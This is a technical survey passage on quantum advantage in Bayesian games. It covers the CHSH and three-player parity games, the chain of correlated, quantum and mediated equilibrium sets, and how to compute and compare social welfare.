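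Dahl and Landsburg show the obstacle with the CHSH game. Let $A_0,A_1$ be the answers that Alice would give to her two types and $B_0,B_1$ the answers that Bob would give to his. If all four answers existed at once, the first and last items in the chain $A_1,B_0,A_0,B_1$ could differ only if two neighbours differed somewhere along the way. Hence

$$\Pr(A_1\ne B_1)\le\Pr(A_1\ne B_0)+\Pr(B_0\ne A_0)+\Pr(A_0\ne B_1).$$

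With the quantum strategy, the left side is about 0.85 and each term on the right is about 0.15, so the inequality fails. Quantum players therefore cannot use their measurements to write down a complete plan that assigns an action to each type, so the usual conversion of a Bayesian game into an ordinary one does not work for them.

Deckelbaum found one exception to the need for types, in games that unfold in several steps, where players can base their measurements on what has happened so far. Deckelbaum takes a three-player game in which entanglement guarantees a win and adds a fourth player, whose payoffs encourage choosing the questions at random. The new game formally has complete information, yet it has a quantum equilibrium in which the original three always win, which no classical correlated equilibrium can achieve. This exception confirms the explanation, because the fourth player's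 moves serve the same purpose as types.

Games with types also answer van Enk and Pike's objection, because the players receive ordinary questions, return ordinary answers and collect payoffs from the same table whether or not they share entanglement. Van Enk and Pike allowed that nonclassical correlations might matter in truly nonlocal games, where nobody brings the qubits back together. Most later work on quantum advantage in conflicting-interest games uses games of this kind. Wang and colleagues list examples by La Mura, Bolonek-Lasoń, Cerdà and several others, and note that in all of them the gain in social welfare is itself a violation of a Bell inequality.

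### The three-player parity game

A convenient example with three players comes from a family built on graphs. Groisman, Mc Gettrick and colleagues (2019), in *How Quantum Information can improve Social Welfare*, showed how to turn such games, in which all players originally win or lose together, into games with conflicting interests. Abbott and colleagues introduced the version based on a triangle and call it $\mathrm{NC}(C_3)$. Each player has a type and an answer that are single bits, and only four combinations of types occur, each with probability 1/4:

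| Types $t_1t_2t_3$ | Sum of the answers must be | Winning answers $a_1a_2a_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 010 | even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 001 | even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 111 | odd | 100, 010, 001, 111 |

The types are not independent. A player with type 1 knows that the other two either both have type 0 or both have type 1, and considers the two cases equally likely. A player with type 0 knows that exactly one of the others has type 1, but not which one.

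The parity condition decides whether the group wins, and each player's own answer decides how much that player earns:

$$u_i(t,a)=\begin{cases}v_0&\text{if the parity is right and }a_i=0,\\v_1&\text{if the parity is right and }a_i=1,\\0&\text{if the parity is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

with $v_0$ and $v_1$ both positive. If they are equal, this is a common-interest game, and a pseudo-telepathy game at that.

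Unequal values create a conflict between the players. If $v_1>v_0$ and the types are 100, the best winning answers contain two 1s and one 0, and each player wants somebody else to give the 0. If $v_0>v_1$, the conflict arises for the types 111, where somebody must answer 1 and each player wants another to do it. The first conflict can arise for three of the four type combinations and the second for only one.

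The conflict also affects the choice of strategy. With $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, if everybody always answers 0, the group wins unless the types are 111, so each player expects 3/4. If the first player instead copies their type as their answer, the group loses on 100 but wins on 111, so it still wins three rounds in four. The other two still expect 3/4, but the first player earns 2 on 111 and expects $(0+1+1+2)/4=1$. Each player would therefore prefer to be the one who copies, but if two of them do, the group wins on only one of the four type combinations and everyone's expected payoff falls to 1/4.

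## Choosing what the players may share

The rules of the parity game fix the types, the answers and the payoffs, but not what the three players may share before they answer. A stronger shared resource makes more correlations possible, and each of these is a candidate for an equilibrium. But a resource may also give each player more ways to deviate, which can only rule out equilibria, since an equilibrium has to withstand every deviation. The table shows the six usual choices of shared resource, ordered by the equilibria they allow.

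| Resource | Equilibria | Whom the players must trust | What a player can learn about the others' types | What a deviating player can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | $\mathrm{Nash}(G)$ | nobody | nothing beyond the prior | change the answer |
| Shared randomness | $\mathrm{Corr}(G)$ | whoever hands out the signals | nothing beyond the prior | change the answer after seeing the signal |
| Shared quantum state | $Q(G)$ | whoever prepares the state | nothing beyond the prior | make any measurement |
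| Classical access to quantum devices | $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ | whoever builds or runs the devices | nothing beyond the prior | enter a false type, change the output |
| Any no-signalling advice | $\mathrm{BI}(G)$ | a mediator who hears all types | nothing beyond the prior | report a false type, change the answer |
| Unrestricted mediator | $\mathrm{Comm}(G)$ | a mediator who hears all types | whatever the mediator passes on | report a false type, change the answer |

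Players without advice can still randomise, but each does so separately, so their answers are independent for given types. Shared randomness can correlate the answers without anyone revealing their type. If all players can observe the same public signal, such as the weather, they need no organiser. But some equilibria require someone to give different players different signals in private. Auletta and colleagues give the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

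Someone trustworthy also has to supply a shared quantum state, but can do so before the players receive their types. The players need equipment to store and measure their particles. Abbott and colleagues expect that only well-resourced organisations will own such equipment in the near future, which is one reason they introduced classical access. A player sends a message to a nearby "quantum centre", which measures a particle on the player's behalf and sends back the result. No single centre has to receive every player's message. Alternatively, each player receives a sealed device before the game, enters an input and reads an output.

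The remaining no-signalling correlations, such as the PR box, require the players to tell a mediator their types and trust the mediator to keep them secret. Auletta and colleagues imagine competing companies that would gain from coordinating their new products but cannot risk exposing trade secrets to each other.

### Misreporting to a mediator

In a game with a mediator, player $i$ sends a message $f_i(t_i)$, receives a reply $s_i$ and gives the answer $g_i(t_i,s_i)$. Many different systems of messages and replies produce the same table $P(a|t)$. A *canonical solution* replaces them with one procedure, in which every player reports their type, the mediator applies the functions $f_i$ and $g_i$ for them, and every player gives the answer the mediator returns. The payoffs stay the same. Players also have no new incentive to deviate, because anyone who gains from a false report or a changed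 answer could have gained in the original game by altering $f_i$ or $g_i$ in the same way. Every equilibrium with a mediator therefore has a canonical counterpart, a result economists call the revelation principle.

A canonical solution leaves a player two ways to disobey, which can be combined: report a false type $r_i$, and turn the recommended answer $a_i$ into another answer $\mu(a_i)$. The table $P$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$, true type $t_i$, reported type $r_i$ and function $\mu$ from answers to answers,

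$$\sum_{t_{-i},a}\Pi(t)\,P(a|t)\,u_i(t,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i},a}\Pi(t)\,P(a|r_i\,t_{-i})\,u_i\big(t,\mu(a_i)\,a_{-i}\big).$$

The left side is, up to a constant factor, the payoff to a player of type $t_i$ who reports their type honestly and follows the advice. The same inequality defines $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$, $\mathrm{BI}(G)$ and $\mathrm{Comm}(G)$, which differ only in the tables they allow. $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ allows quantum tables, $\mathrm{BI}(G)$ allows no-signalling tables, and $\mathrm{Comm}(G)$ allows any table. With two types and two answers, a player of a given type has two possible reports and four ways of turning advice into an answer, which makes eight plans. One of these is to report honestly and follow the advice, so there are seven inequalities per type, or 42 for three players.

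To apply the test to the parity game, suppose the mediator picks one of the four winning answer triples at random when the reports form a permitted combination (100, 010, 001 or 111). For any other reports, it picks one of all eight triples at random. Any two players' answers are then independent fair coin flips whatever the reports, so the advice is no-signalling. Obedient players always win and answer 0 and 1 equally often, so each has an expected payoff of $(v_0+v_1)/2$, or 3/2 if $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$.

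A player who reports honestly but changes the answer makes the parity wrong and earns nothing. Someone who always answers 1 wins only when the advice was 1, and expects $v_1/2$. A false report does not help either. Every permitted combination contains an odd number of 1s, so one false report makes it forbidden, and the mediator then picks at random. The deviating player wins half the time and expects at most the larger of $v_0/2$ and $v_1/2$. Reporting honestly and following the advice gives a higher expected payoff than these deviations, so it is an equilibrium for all positive $v_0$ and $v_1$.

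Social welfare can be higher if the mediator's advice reveals more about the players' types. With $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$ as before, suppose that when exactly one player has type 1, the mediator chooses one of the three at random to answer 0 and tells the other two to answer 1. When all three have type 1, it tells them all to answer 1. The players share 5 points in each of the first three combinations and 6 in the last, so the social welfare is $(3\times5+6)/12=7/4$. No table can give more, because these are the largest possible totals. If the mediator still answers forbidden reports at random, a player who misreports their type earns at most 1 on average, while an honest player earns 5/3 with type 0 and 11/6 with type 1. But the advice can now reveal the other players' types, since a player with type 1 who is told to answer 0 knows that both others have type 0.

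No-signalling advice cannot reach 7/4. Reaching it would require everyone to answer 1 on 111. Since a player's advice may not depend on the others' types, a player with type 1 would then always answer 1. On 100, players 2 and 3, who both have type 0, would therefore have to give one 0 and one 1. Their answers may not depend on player 1's type, so they would also have to differ on 000. By the same argument, 010 and 001 require the other two pairs of players to differ on 000. All three players would then have to give different answers, which is impossible because each answer is either 0 or 1.

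### Choosing a measurement

A player who holds part of a quantum state can do more than lie about a type. A quantum solution consists of a state $\rho$ and a measurement $M^{t_i}$ for each type of each player. It is a *quantum equilibrium* if, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every measurement $N$ on that player's system,

$$\sum_{t_{-i},a}\Pi(t)\,u_i(t,a)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho\big(M^{t_1}_{a_1}\otimes\cdots\otimes M^{t_i}_{a_i}\otimes\cdots\otimes M^{t_n}_{a_n}\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i},a}\Pi(t)\,u_i(t,a)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho\big(M^{t_1}_{a_1}\otimes\cdots\otimes N_{a_i}\otimes\cdots\otimes M^{t_n}_{a_n}\big).$$

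With the state and the other players' measurements held fixed, the right side is linear in $N$. A semidefinite program, an efficiently solvable kind of optimisation over matrices, can therefore find its maximum over the infinitely many possible measurements. Auletta et al. and Abbott et al. both recommend running this check for each player.

Misreporting and relabelling are special cases. A player who pretends to have type $r_i$ and then changes the result $s$ into $\mu(s)$ is in effect making the measurement

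$$N_{a}=\sum_{s:\,\mu(s)=a}M^{r_i}_{s}.$$

An equilibrium that withstands every measurement therefore withstands these too, which proves $Q(G)\subseteq Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$. Players who can only choose inputs to a quantum device have at least as many equilibria as players who own the particles. Abbott and colleagues also prove that in some games the players using the device have more, because an owner can measure at an angle the device doesn't offer.

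*Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) compares choosing a measurement to choosing a report to a mediator, with the measured value taking the place of the mediator's reply. Auletta and colleagues make the comparison exact by imagining a mediator who accepts the description of any measurement as a message and replies with a result drawn according to the Born rule. A quantum solution is an equilibrium if and only if the corresponding plan is an equilibrium with this mediator. In these terms, the two quantum settings differ only in the range of measurements a player may request.

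This is also why quantum equilibria have no clear canonical form. The table $P$ is enough for the test when there is a mediator, but not when the players share a state, because different states and measurements can produce the same table while leaving the players different opportunities to deviate.

### Advice that reveals too much

Shared randomness has a similar complication. A signal that does not depend on the types has to work for whichever type the player has, so it amounts to a complete plan, a function from types to answers. Auletta and colleagues call this the *standard form* of a correlated equilibrium. Players therefore learn both what to answer and what they would have answered with another type. Milchtaich explains that this extra information can be harmful because the players' answers are correlated. It may reveal what the others will do, and a player who knows this may no longer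 want to follow the plan.

A game that Wang and colleagues build from the CHSH game shows the danger of giving a player advice for every type he might have. Alice has no type and announces two bits, $x$ and $a$. Bob has a random type $y$ and answers with a bit $b$. Both earn a point if $a\oplus b=xy$. Bob also guesses $x$, gaining points at Alice's expense if he is right and losing points if he is wrong. A mediator can pick $x$ and $a$ at random, tell Alice both, hear $y$ from Bob and send him $a\oplus xy$. Both then earn the point every round, and the bit Bob receives is random and carries no information about $x$. Replacing this mediator with shared randomness would require giving Bob his answers for both types in advance, $a$ and $a\oplus x$. Adding them modulo 2 gives $x$, so Bob would stop guessing at random and collect the reward every time.

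The table in this example is local, since shared randomness reproduces its probabilities exactly. It is an equilibrium when Bob can query a mediator once, but not when he holds the randomness himself. Abbott and colleagues write $\mathrm{Corr}(G)$ for the equilibria that arise when players query a local correlation through a mediator. Their set can therefore be larger than the one Auletta and colleagues denote by the same symbol.

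Quantum mechanics provides some of this secrecy without a mediator, because a player who makes one measurement can no longer learn the result of an incompatible one. Milchtaich proves that if each player may choose only among compatible measurements, quantum mechanisms achieve no more than classical ones in which a player's report affects only the messages that player receives. Wang and colleagues use unentangled qubits to show that entanglement is not always necessary.

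### The chain of equilibrium sets

For every game $G$, the six sets fit inside one another:

$$\mathrm{Nash}(G)\subseteq\mathrm{Corr}(G)\subseteq Q(G)\subseteq Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)\subseteq\mathrm{BI}(G)\subseteq\mathrm{Comm}(G).$$

The first inclusion holds because a Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium whose signals are independent. The second needs an argument, because players with a quantum state can deviate in more ways than players with a classical signal. Auletta and colleagues encode the signals in a diagonal state. Any measurement of this state only reads the signal and perhaps adds private randomness, so the original equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The third inclusion holds because restricting players to classical access removes deviations. The last two hold because the deviations stay the same while the set of permitted tables grows.

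In some games, the choice of resource doesn't affect anyone's payoff. One example is a two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to an amount that depends only on the players' types. Each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees a certain expected payoff whatever the other does, and the two guarantees add up to the expected total. So neither player can get more than their guarantee in any equilibrium, even with an unrestricted mediator. Auletta and colleagues use this to explain why a group of conflicting-interest games that Nicolas Brunner and Noah Linden published in 2013 showed no quantum advantage.

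### Two games from Auletta and colleagues

One of their games has the same types and parity condition as the running example but divides the winnings differently. If the players win with two equal answers and one different, the odd one out earns $\varepsilon$ and the others earn 1 each, where $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. If they win with three equal answers, each earns $(2+\varepsilon)/3$. Everybody wants to avoid being the odd one out, but every win gives the group a total of $2+\varepsilon$. Players with shared randomness win at most three rounds in four, so their welfare is at most $(2+\varepsilon)/4$. A mediator who picks among the winning answers at random, as in the parity game, gives each player $(2+\varepsilon)/3$ on average. For $\varepsilon=1/2$, these values are 0.625 and about 0.833. Players with an entangled state can also reach $(2+\varepsilon)/3$, and a mediator who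 leaks types cannot improve on it, because the group already wins every round.

Their 2017 text also contains a version in which the types 111 come up half the time and a unanimous win pays each player only $\varepsilon$. It gives the best correlated equilibrium as $(2+\varepsilon)/6$ per player, against $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ with no-signalling advice. The first number is too low, because if player 1 always answers 1 and the other two answer the opposite of their types, nobody gains by deviating and the average payoff is $5(2+\varepsilon)/18$. This exceeds $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ when $\varepsilon < 1/4$, so the comparison holds for every $\varepsilon$ only in the game with equally likely types.

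The other game is meant to show that leaking information can reduce welfare. Two players have independent random types. If both have type 1, they earn 1 each for different answers and nothing for equal ones. Otherwise they face a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which 0 is always the better answer. If both answer 0, each earns $1-\varepsilon$, but if only one does, that player earns 2 and the other earns nothing. A player with type 0 knows that they are in the dilemma and answers 0, but a player with type 1 cannot tell which situation applies. In one correlated equilibrium, a shared coin flip selects one of the players. The selected player answers 1 if their type is 1 and 0 otherwise, while the other player always answers 0. Each player's expected payoff is $1-\varepsilon/2$.

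Auletta and colleagues state that every communication equilibrium with at least this welfare is a correlated equilibrium, so any mediator who leaks types must do worse. The claim is false, because their proof uses one inequality in the wrong direction. When $\varepsilon=1/2$, the correlated equilibrium has welfare 3/4, but a mediator who leaks types can achieve 19/24, or about 0.79. When both players have type 1, this mediator picks one at random to answer 1. When only one has type 1, with probability 2/3 the mediator tells that player to answer 1. All other recommendations are 0. This leaks information, because a player with type 1 is told to answer 1 more often when the other has type 0. It is still an equilibrium, because a player with type 1 who reports 0 expects at most 7/12, the same as from honesty, and a player with type 0 who reports 1 expects at most 7/8 instead of 1. The game therefore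 does not show that the best equilibrium has to keep types private.

### Five definitions, then eleven

Economists noticed long before the quantum work that Aumann's idea can be extended to games with types in several ways. *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges, 1993) surveys four definitions from the literature, shows that they are not equivalent and adds a fifth approach. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges, 2006) re-examines some of the definitions because of a mistake in the earlier paper.

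Two of the classical definitions differ in how much a player learns about the plan. In a *strategic-form* correlated equilibrium (corresponding to $\mathrm{Corr}(G)$), each player receives a complete function from types to answers. In an *agent-normal-form* correlated equilibrium, each type of each player counts as a separate person with separate advice, so Bob with type 0 never sees the advice for Bob with type 1 and cannot obtain it by lying. Forges proved in 1993 that the second definition fits Aumann's account of correlated equilibrium as the behaviour of players who act rationally on their beliefs.

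Wang and colleagues extended the classification to quantum advice and identified eleven notions, which fall into three groups. In group A, the players hold the advice themselves, as randomness or as a quantum state. In group B, they query a device or a mediator and may report a false type. In group H, for "honest", the mediator knows the true types, so the players can deviate only by changing the answer.

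| Correlation | A: players hold the advice | B: players query a device | H: true types are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A1: $\mathrm{Corr}(G)$; A2: separable quantum states | B1 | H1: agent normal form |
| Quantum | A3: $Q(G)$ | B2: $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ | H2 |
| No-signalling | none | B3: $\mathrm{BI}(G)$ | H3 |
| Unrestricted | none | B4: $\mathrm{Comm}(G)$ | H4 |

The sets grow towards the right because players have fewer ways to deviate, and downwards because more tables are available. If nobody has a private type, all eleven coincide with Aumann's original set. Milchtaich's classification has seven nested classes, with quantum correlated equilibria near the middle. The only classes above them use classical mechanisms whose messages to a player may depend on the other players' types.

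Every equilibrium from a separable state (A2) is also an equilibrium with a local device (B1). Wang and colleagues leave open whether a local device can support an equilibrium that no separable state can, and nobody has settled the question. They also look for a game with opposed interests that separates quantum devices (B2) from general no-signalling advice (B3), and suggest that their own construction might supply one. The conflicting-interest game of Pappa and colleagues already separates them. Auletta and colleagues point out that the PR box, which is not a quantum correlation, is an equilibrium of that game and gives each player 3/4.

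## Measuring welfare and computing the best classical result

A claim of quantum advantage compares the welfare that players reach with entanglement to the highest welfare they could reach in equilibrium with shared randomness. The classical value has to be a true maximum, because otherwise a better classical equilibrium might match or exceed the quantum result. This maximum is usually easier to compute than the quantum value.

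### The linear program

In the standard form of a correlated equilibrium, each player's signal is a function from types to actions. Finding the best equilibrium therefore means searching over probability distributions on lists of these functions, one for each player.

1. List every player's functions and combine them into profiles $\sigma=(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$.
2. Compute the welfare of each profile, $w(\sigma)=\frac1n\sum_{i,t}\Pi(t)\,u_i(t,\sigma(t))$.
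3. Give each profile an unknown probability $Q(\sigma)\ge0$, with all of them summing to 1.
4. For every player $i$, function $\sigma_i$, type $t_i$ and alternative action $a_i'$, write down the *obedience constraint*

$$\sum_{\sigma_{-i},\,t_{-i}}Q(\sigma)\,\Pi(t)\Big[u_i\big(t,\sigma(t)\big)-u_i\big(t,a_i'\,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})\big)\Big]\ge0.$$

5. Maximise $\sum_\sigma Q(\sigma)\,w(\sigma)$ subject to these constraints.

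The obedience constraints are the usual test for a classical correlated equilibrium, with each player's function as the signal. Both the constraints and the welfare are linear in the unknowns $Q(\sigma)$, so maximizing welfare is a *linear program*, which standard software solves exactly.

The parity game has $4^3=64$ profiles and 24 obedience constraints (three players, four functions, two types, one alternative answer). The problem grows quickly for games with more types, because the number of functions is exponential in the number of types. Wang and colleagues needed 20,736 unknowns for a game based on the magic square, and solved it only for a few values of its payoff parameter. Auletta and colleagues point out that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even in common-interest games, so nobody expects a method that is fast for all large games.

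### The classical solution of the parity game

In the three-player parity game, fixed answers that won on all four type combinations would have to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}a_1(1)\oplus a_2(0)\oplus a_3(0)&=0,\\a_1(0)\oplus a_2(1)\oplus a_3(0)&=0,\\a_1(0)\oplus a_2(0)\oplus a_3(1)&=0,\\a_1(1)\oplus a_2(1)\oplus a_3(1)&=1.\end{aligned}$$

As in the CHSH game, every answer appears twice, so the left sides add up to 0 modulo 2 and the right sides to 1. An odd number of equations must therefore fail. Of the 64 profiles, 32 lose on one question and 32 lose on three.

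This already limits the welfare. Suppose that $v_0\le v_1$. On 100, 010 and 001, the best winning answers contain a single 0 and earn the group $v_0+2v_1$. On 111 all three can answer 1 and earn $3v_1$. Since the players lose at least one question, the best they can hope for is to lose one of the first three, which leaves $2(v_0+2v_1)+3v_1=2v_0+7v_1$. Each question has probability 1/4 and there are three players, so

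$$SW\le\frac{2v_0+7v_1}{12}\qquad\text{if }v_0\le v_1.$$

If $v_0\ge v_1$, the best plan is to lose on 111 and answer 0 everywhere else, which gives $SW\le 9v_0/12=3v_0/4$. Shared randomness only averages over strategy profiles, so it cannot raise welfare above either bound.

We still have to check that equilibria reach them. For $v_0\le v_1$, let players 1 and 2 always answer 1 while player 3 answers with their own type. The players lose only on 001. The table gives each player's expected payoff given their type, assuming the others follow this strategy.

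| Player | Type | Possible questions | Following the plan | Switching the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 010 won, 001 lost | $v_1/2$ | $v_0/2$ |
| 1 | 1 | 100 won, 111 won | $v_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 won, 001 lost | $v_1/2$ | $v_0/2$ |
| 2 | 1 | 010 won, 111 won | $v_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 won, 010 won | $v_0$ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 001 lost, 111 won | $v_1/2$ | $v_0/2$ |

No player gains by switching as long as $v_0\le v_1$, and randomising between the two answers only gives an average of the last two columns. So this is an equilibrium, with welfare exactly $(2v_0+7v_1)/12$.

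If everybody always answers 0, a player with type 0 wins on both possible questions and would lose both by switching. A player with type 1 wins on one question and loses on the other, 111. This player expects $v_0/2$ from answering 0 and $v_1/2$ from switching to 1, so the profile is an equilibrium when $v_0\ge v_1$, with welfare $3v_0/4$.

The same reasoning applies to all 64 profiles. Every player's answer affects the outcome of every question, so a player who switches turns each win into a loss and each loss into a win. If $v_0\ne v_1$, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when it loses a single question and all three players give the answer with the higher payoff on that question. For $v_1>v_0$ there are six pure equilibria. In three of them, two players always answer 1 and the third repeats their type. In the other three, one player always answers 1 and two answer the opposite of their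 type, which gives a lower welfare of $(4v_0+5v_1)/12$.

For $v_0\le v_1$, Abbott and colleagues name a different profile as the best classical equilibrium, in which two players repeat their type and one always answers 1. This profile is an equilibrium only if $v_0=v_1$. If player 3 is the one who always answers 1, the group loses on 001. Player 1 with type 0 then expects $v_0/2$ from answering 0 and $v_1/2$ from answering 1, so would switch whenever $v_1>v_0$. Player 3 with type 1 would switch whenever $v_0>v_1$. The error does not change the classical limit, because this profile also has welfare $(2v_0+7v_1)/12$.

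### When a Bell inequality is enough

Finding the best classical welfare in the parity game required no linear program. Social welfare is a weighted sum of the probabilities $P(a|t)$, and bounding it by its maximum over local correlations gives a Bell inequality. Every classical correlated equilibrium produces a local correlation, so its welfare cannot exceed this maximum. The maximum is the best classical equilibrium welfare if some profile that attains it is also an equilibrium. This always holds in common-interest games, and it also happens to hold in the parity game.

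The profile with the highest welfare is not always an equilibrium. In one of the five-player games of Groisman and colleagues, the players sit in a ring. Either all five have type 1 and their answers must have an odd sum, or just one has type 1 and the answers of that player and the two neighbours must have an even sum. These six combinations of types are equally likely. After a win, each player earns $v_0$ for answering 0 or $v_1$ for answering 1. With $v_0=2/3$ and $v_1=1$, the highest welfare of any fixed profile is $7/9\approx0.778$, reached when every player answers the opposite of their type. But this profile loses whenever all five have type 1. A player with type 1 who follows it earns 2/3 half the time, and could earn 1 half the time by switching to answer 1.

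Groisman and colleagues list the pure Nash equilibria, the best of which has welfare $23/30\approx0.767$. Shared randomness improves on it slightly. With probability 16/21, a mediator tells every player to answer the opposite of their type. Otherwise, the mediator picks one player at random to always answer 1 and tells the other four to answer the opposite of their type. A player told to answer the opposite does not know which case applies. For a player of type 1, obeying rather than switching lowers the payoff by 1/3 in the first case (counting each question with weight 1) and raises it by 4/3 in the second. The second case occurs with somebody else picked with probability 4/21, so the two effects cancel and the player has no reason to switch. The welfare is $97/126\approx0.770$, and linear-programming duality confirms that no classical correlated equilibrium does better. Entangled players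 reach $5/6\approx0.833$, so a quantum advantage remains, but neither the Bell inequality nor the list of Nash equilibria gives the best classical equilibrium welfare.

A Bell inequality for one game can also fail to bound classical welfare in a game derived from it. In the version of CHSH by Wang and colleagues, Alice announces $x$ and $a$ herself and Bob tries to guess $x$. A correct guess gives him $4\Lambda$ points and takes $8\Lambda$ from her, and a wrong guess reverses the signs, where $\Lambda>0$ sets the stakes. Suppose Alice always announces $x=0$ and $a=0$, while Bob answers 0 and guesses 0. They win the common point every time, and their average payoff is $1-2\Lambda$. Alice earns $1-8\Lambda$, and by announcing $x=1$ she would earn $\tfrac12+8\Lambda$. The profile is therefore stable for $\Lambda\le1/32$, and at $\Lambda=1/32$ its welfare is 15/16, more than the 0.854 that entangled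 players get in CHSH.

Wang and colleagues find that the best classical welfare falls to 3/4 once $\Lambda$ reaches 1/8. This threshold is correct, but they explain it by treating the profile just described as stable up to 1/8, when Alice in fact abandons it above 1/32. If Bob's advice lets him guess $x$ with probability $(1+\delta)/2$, the players can win the common point with probability at most $\tfrac34+\tfrac\delta4$, while the guessing lowers their average by $2\Lambda\delta$. When $\Lambda\ge 1/8$, this loss is at least as large as the gain of at most $\delta/4$.

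### Differences and ratios

With $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, the classical limit of the parity game is 4/3. Abbott and colleagues give an entangled strategy that earns every player $(v_0+v_1)/2$, here 3/2. The simplest comparison is the difference, 1/6 of a point per player, but doubling all payoffs doubles it. Abbott and colleagues deal with this by fixing $v_0+v_1=2$. In those units, the same game has a quantum welfare of 1, a classical limit of 8/9 and a difference of 1/9. For three players, papers that report total payoffs rather than payoffs per player will show three times the difference.

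The ratio of quantum to classical welfare, here 9/8, does not depend on the unit. It depends on where zero is. If every player receives an extra $k$ points whatever happens, nobody's incentives change and the equilibria are the same, but the ratio becomes

$$\frac{3/2+k}{4/3+k}.$$

The ratio of quantum to classical welfare is about 1.07 for $k=1$ and 1.5 for $k=-1$, and it grows without limit as $k$ approaches $-4/3$. A large ratio may thus result more from the choice of zero than from entanglement, and the ratio is meaningless if the classical welfare is zero or negative. Groisman and colleagues use the inverse ratio, classical over quantum, which penalties for wrong answers can make arbitrarily small. The difference between quantum and classical welfare is the safer measure if the payoffs have a natural unit, such as money, and the ratio is safer if they also have a natural zero.

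Taking an average or total also treats one player's points as worth as much as another's. The equilibrium constraints don't require this assumption, because each one compares only payoffs of the same player. Multiplying player 3's payoffs by 10 doesn't change the equilibria, but it makes the average depend mostly on player 3.

### Who gains, and at what risk

Equilibria with the same average payoff can divide it very differently between the players. For Pappa and colleagues' conflicting-interest version of CHSH, Auletta and colleagues list classical equilibria with payoffs of (3/4, 3/8), (11/16, 7/16) and (9/16, 9/16). All three have a welfare of 9/16. They can be distinguished by the gap between the players' payoffs or by the payoff of the worst-off player. The gap alone can mislead, because it is also zero when every player earns nothing. The worst-off player's payoff avoids that problem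 but doesn't measure how much the others earn.

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, so identifying one doesn't require weighing one player's gains against another's losses. At the best classical equilibrium of the parity game with $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, the two players who always answer 1 expect 3/2 each and the one who repeats their type expects 1. Entanglement gives all three 3/2, which is a Pareto improvement, though only one player gains. When $v_1=3$, the classical payoffs are 9/4, 9/4 and 5/4, and the entangled strategy gives everyone 2. The average rises from 23/12 to 2 and the worst-off player gains 3/4, but the other two lose 1/4 each, so this is not a Pareto improvement.

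The verdict also depends on whether payoffs are compared before or after the classical roles are assigned. If the players draw lots for these roles, each expects 23/12 before the draw, and all three would prefer entanglement. Comparing expected payoffs before the draw seems fairer in a symmetric game, since shared randomness is allowed anyway. Equality alone is then not a quantum advantage, because a lottery also gives the players equal expected payoffs.

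A Pareto-efficient profile can be unstable. Groisman and colleagues list "Pareto equilibria", where nobody's payoff can rise without lowering somebody else's. These include the five-player profile in which everyone answers the opposite of their type, which a player with type 1 would abandon, as shown above.

Expected payoffs also leave out risk. With $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, a classical player who always answers 1 gets 2 points three times in four and otherwise nothing. The entangled player gets 1 or 2 points with equal probability. Both have an expected payoff of 3/2, but only the entangled player is sure to get something. Groisman and colleagues call this a guaranteed value and say that each player receives the expected payoff in every run. That is true only if $v_0=v_1$. In general, the strategy guarantees a win, which is worth at least the smaller of the two values. *Zero-Error Nash Equilibrium*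 (2025) uses certainty as the criterion and presents games in which entangled players coordinate without error in equilibrium while classical players cannot. This criterion depends on whether the players ever fail, not on how much entanglement raises their average payoff.

### Anarchy, stability and mediation

Economists and computer scientists usually compare equilibria with what a planner could impose. The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, and the *price of stability* divides it by the welfare of the best one. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) added two ratios for shared signals. The *mediation value* is the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best Nash equilibrium, and the *enforcement value* is the highest possible welfare divided by that of the best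 correlated equilibrium.

They illustrate both with a variant of an example by Aumann, in which two players have two actions each:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The best Nash equilibria, $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, each have a total payoff of 6. A mediator who recommends each of the three cells other than $(a_1,b_2)$ with probability 1/3 raises the total to 20/3. A planner could impose $(a_2,b_1)$ for a total of 8. The mediation value is therefore $(20/3)/6 = 10/9$, and the enforcement value is $8/(20/3) = 6/5$.

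Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value never exceeds 4/3 in games of this size with nonnegative payoffs, but has no upper limit once there is a third player, or a third action for one of the two. Because shared randomness alone can produce such large gains over Nash equilibria, comparing entangled players with the best Nash equilibrium risks crediting entanglement with a gain that a shared random signal would also have provided. How often such gains occur is less clear. According to *Extreme Equilibria* (2026), examples in which correlation raises total welfare have largely been confined to specific economic environments.

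In the parity game with $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, the mediation value is 1 because a pure Nash equilibrium reaches the classical limit of 4/3. The other ratios require the worst equilibrium. Any player can ignore their type and answer 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Given what the others do, exactly one of the two answers wins, so the player expects either $\tfrac23\times1$ or $\tfrac13\times2$, both of which equal 2/3. No equilibrium of any kind can therefore give a player less than 2/3. Each player expects exactly 2/3 in a mixed Nash equilibrium where they answer 1 with probability about 0.05 if their type is 0 and about 0.31 if it is 1.

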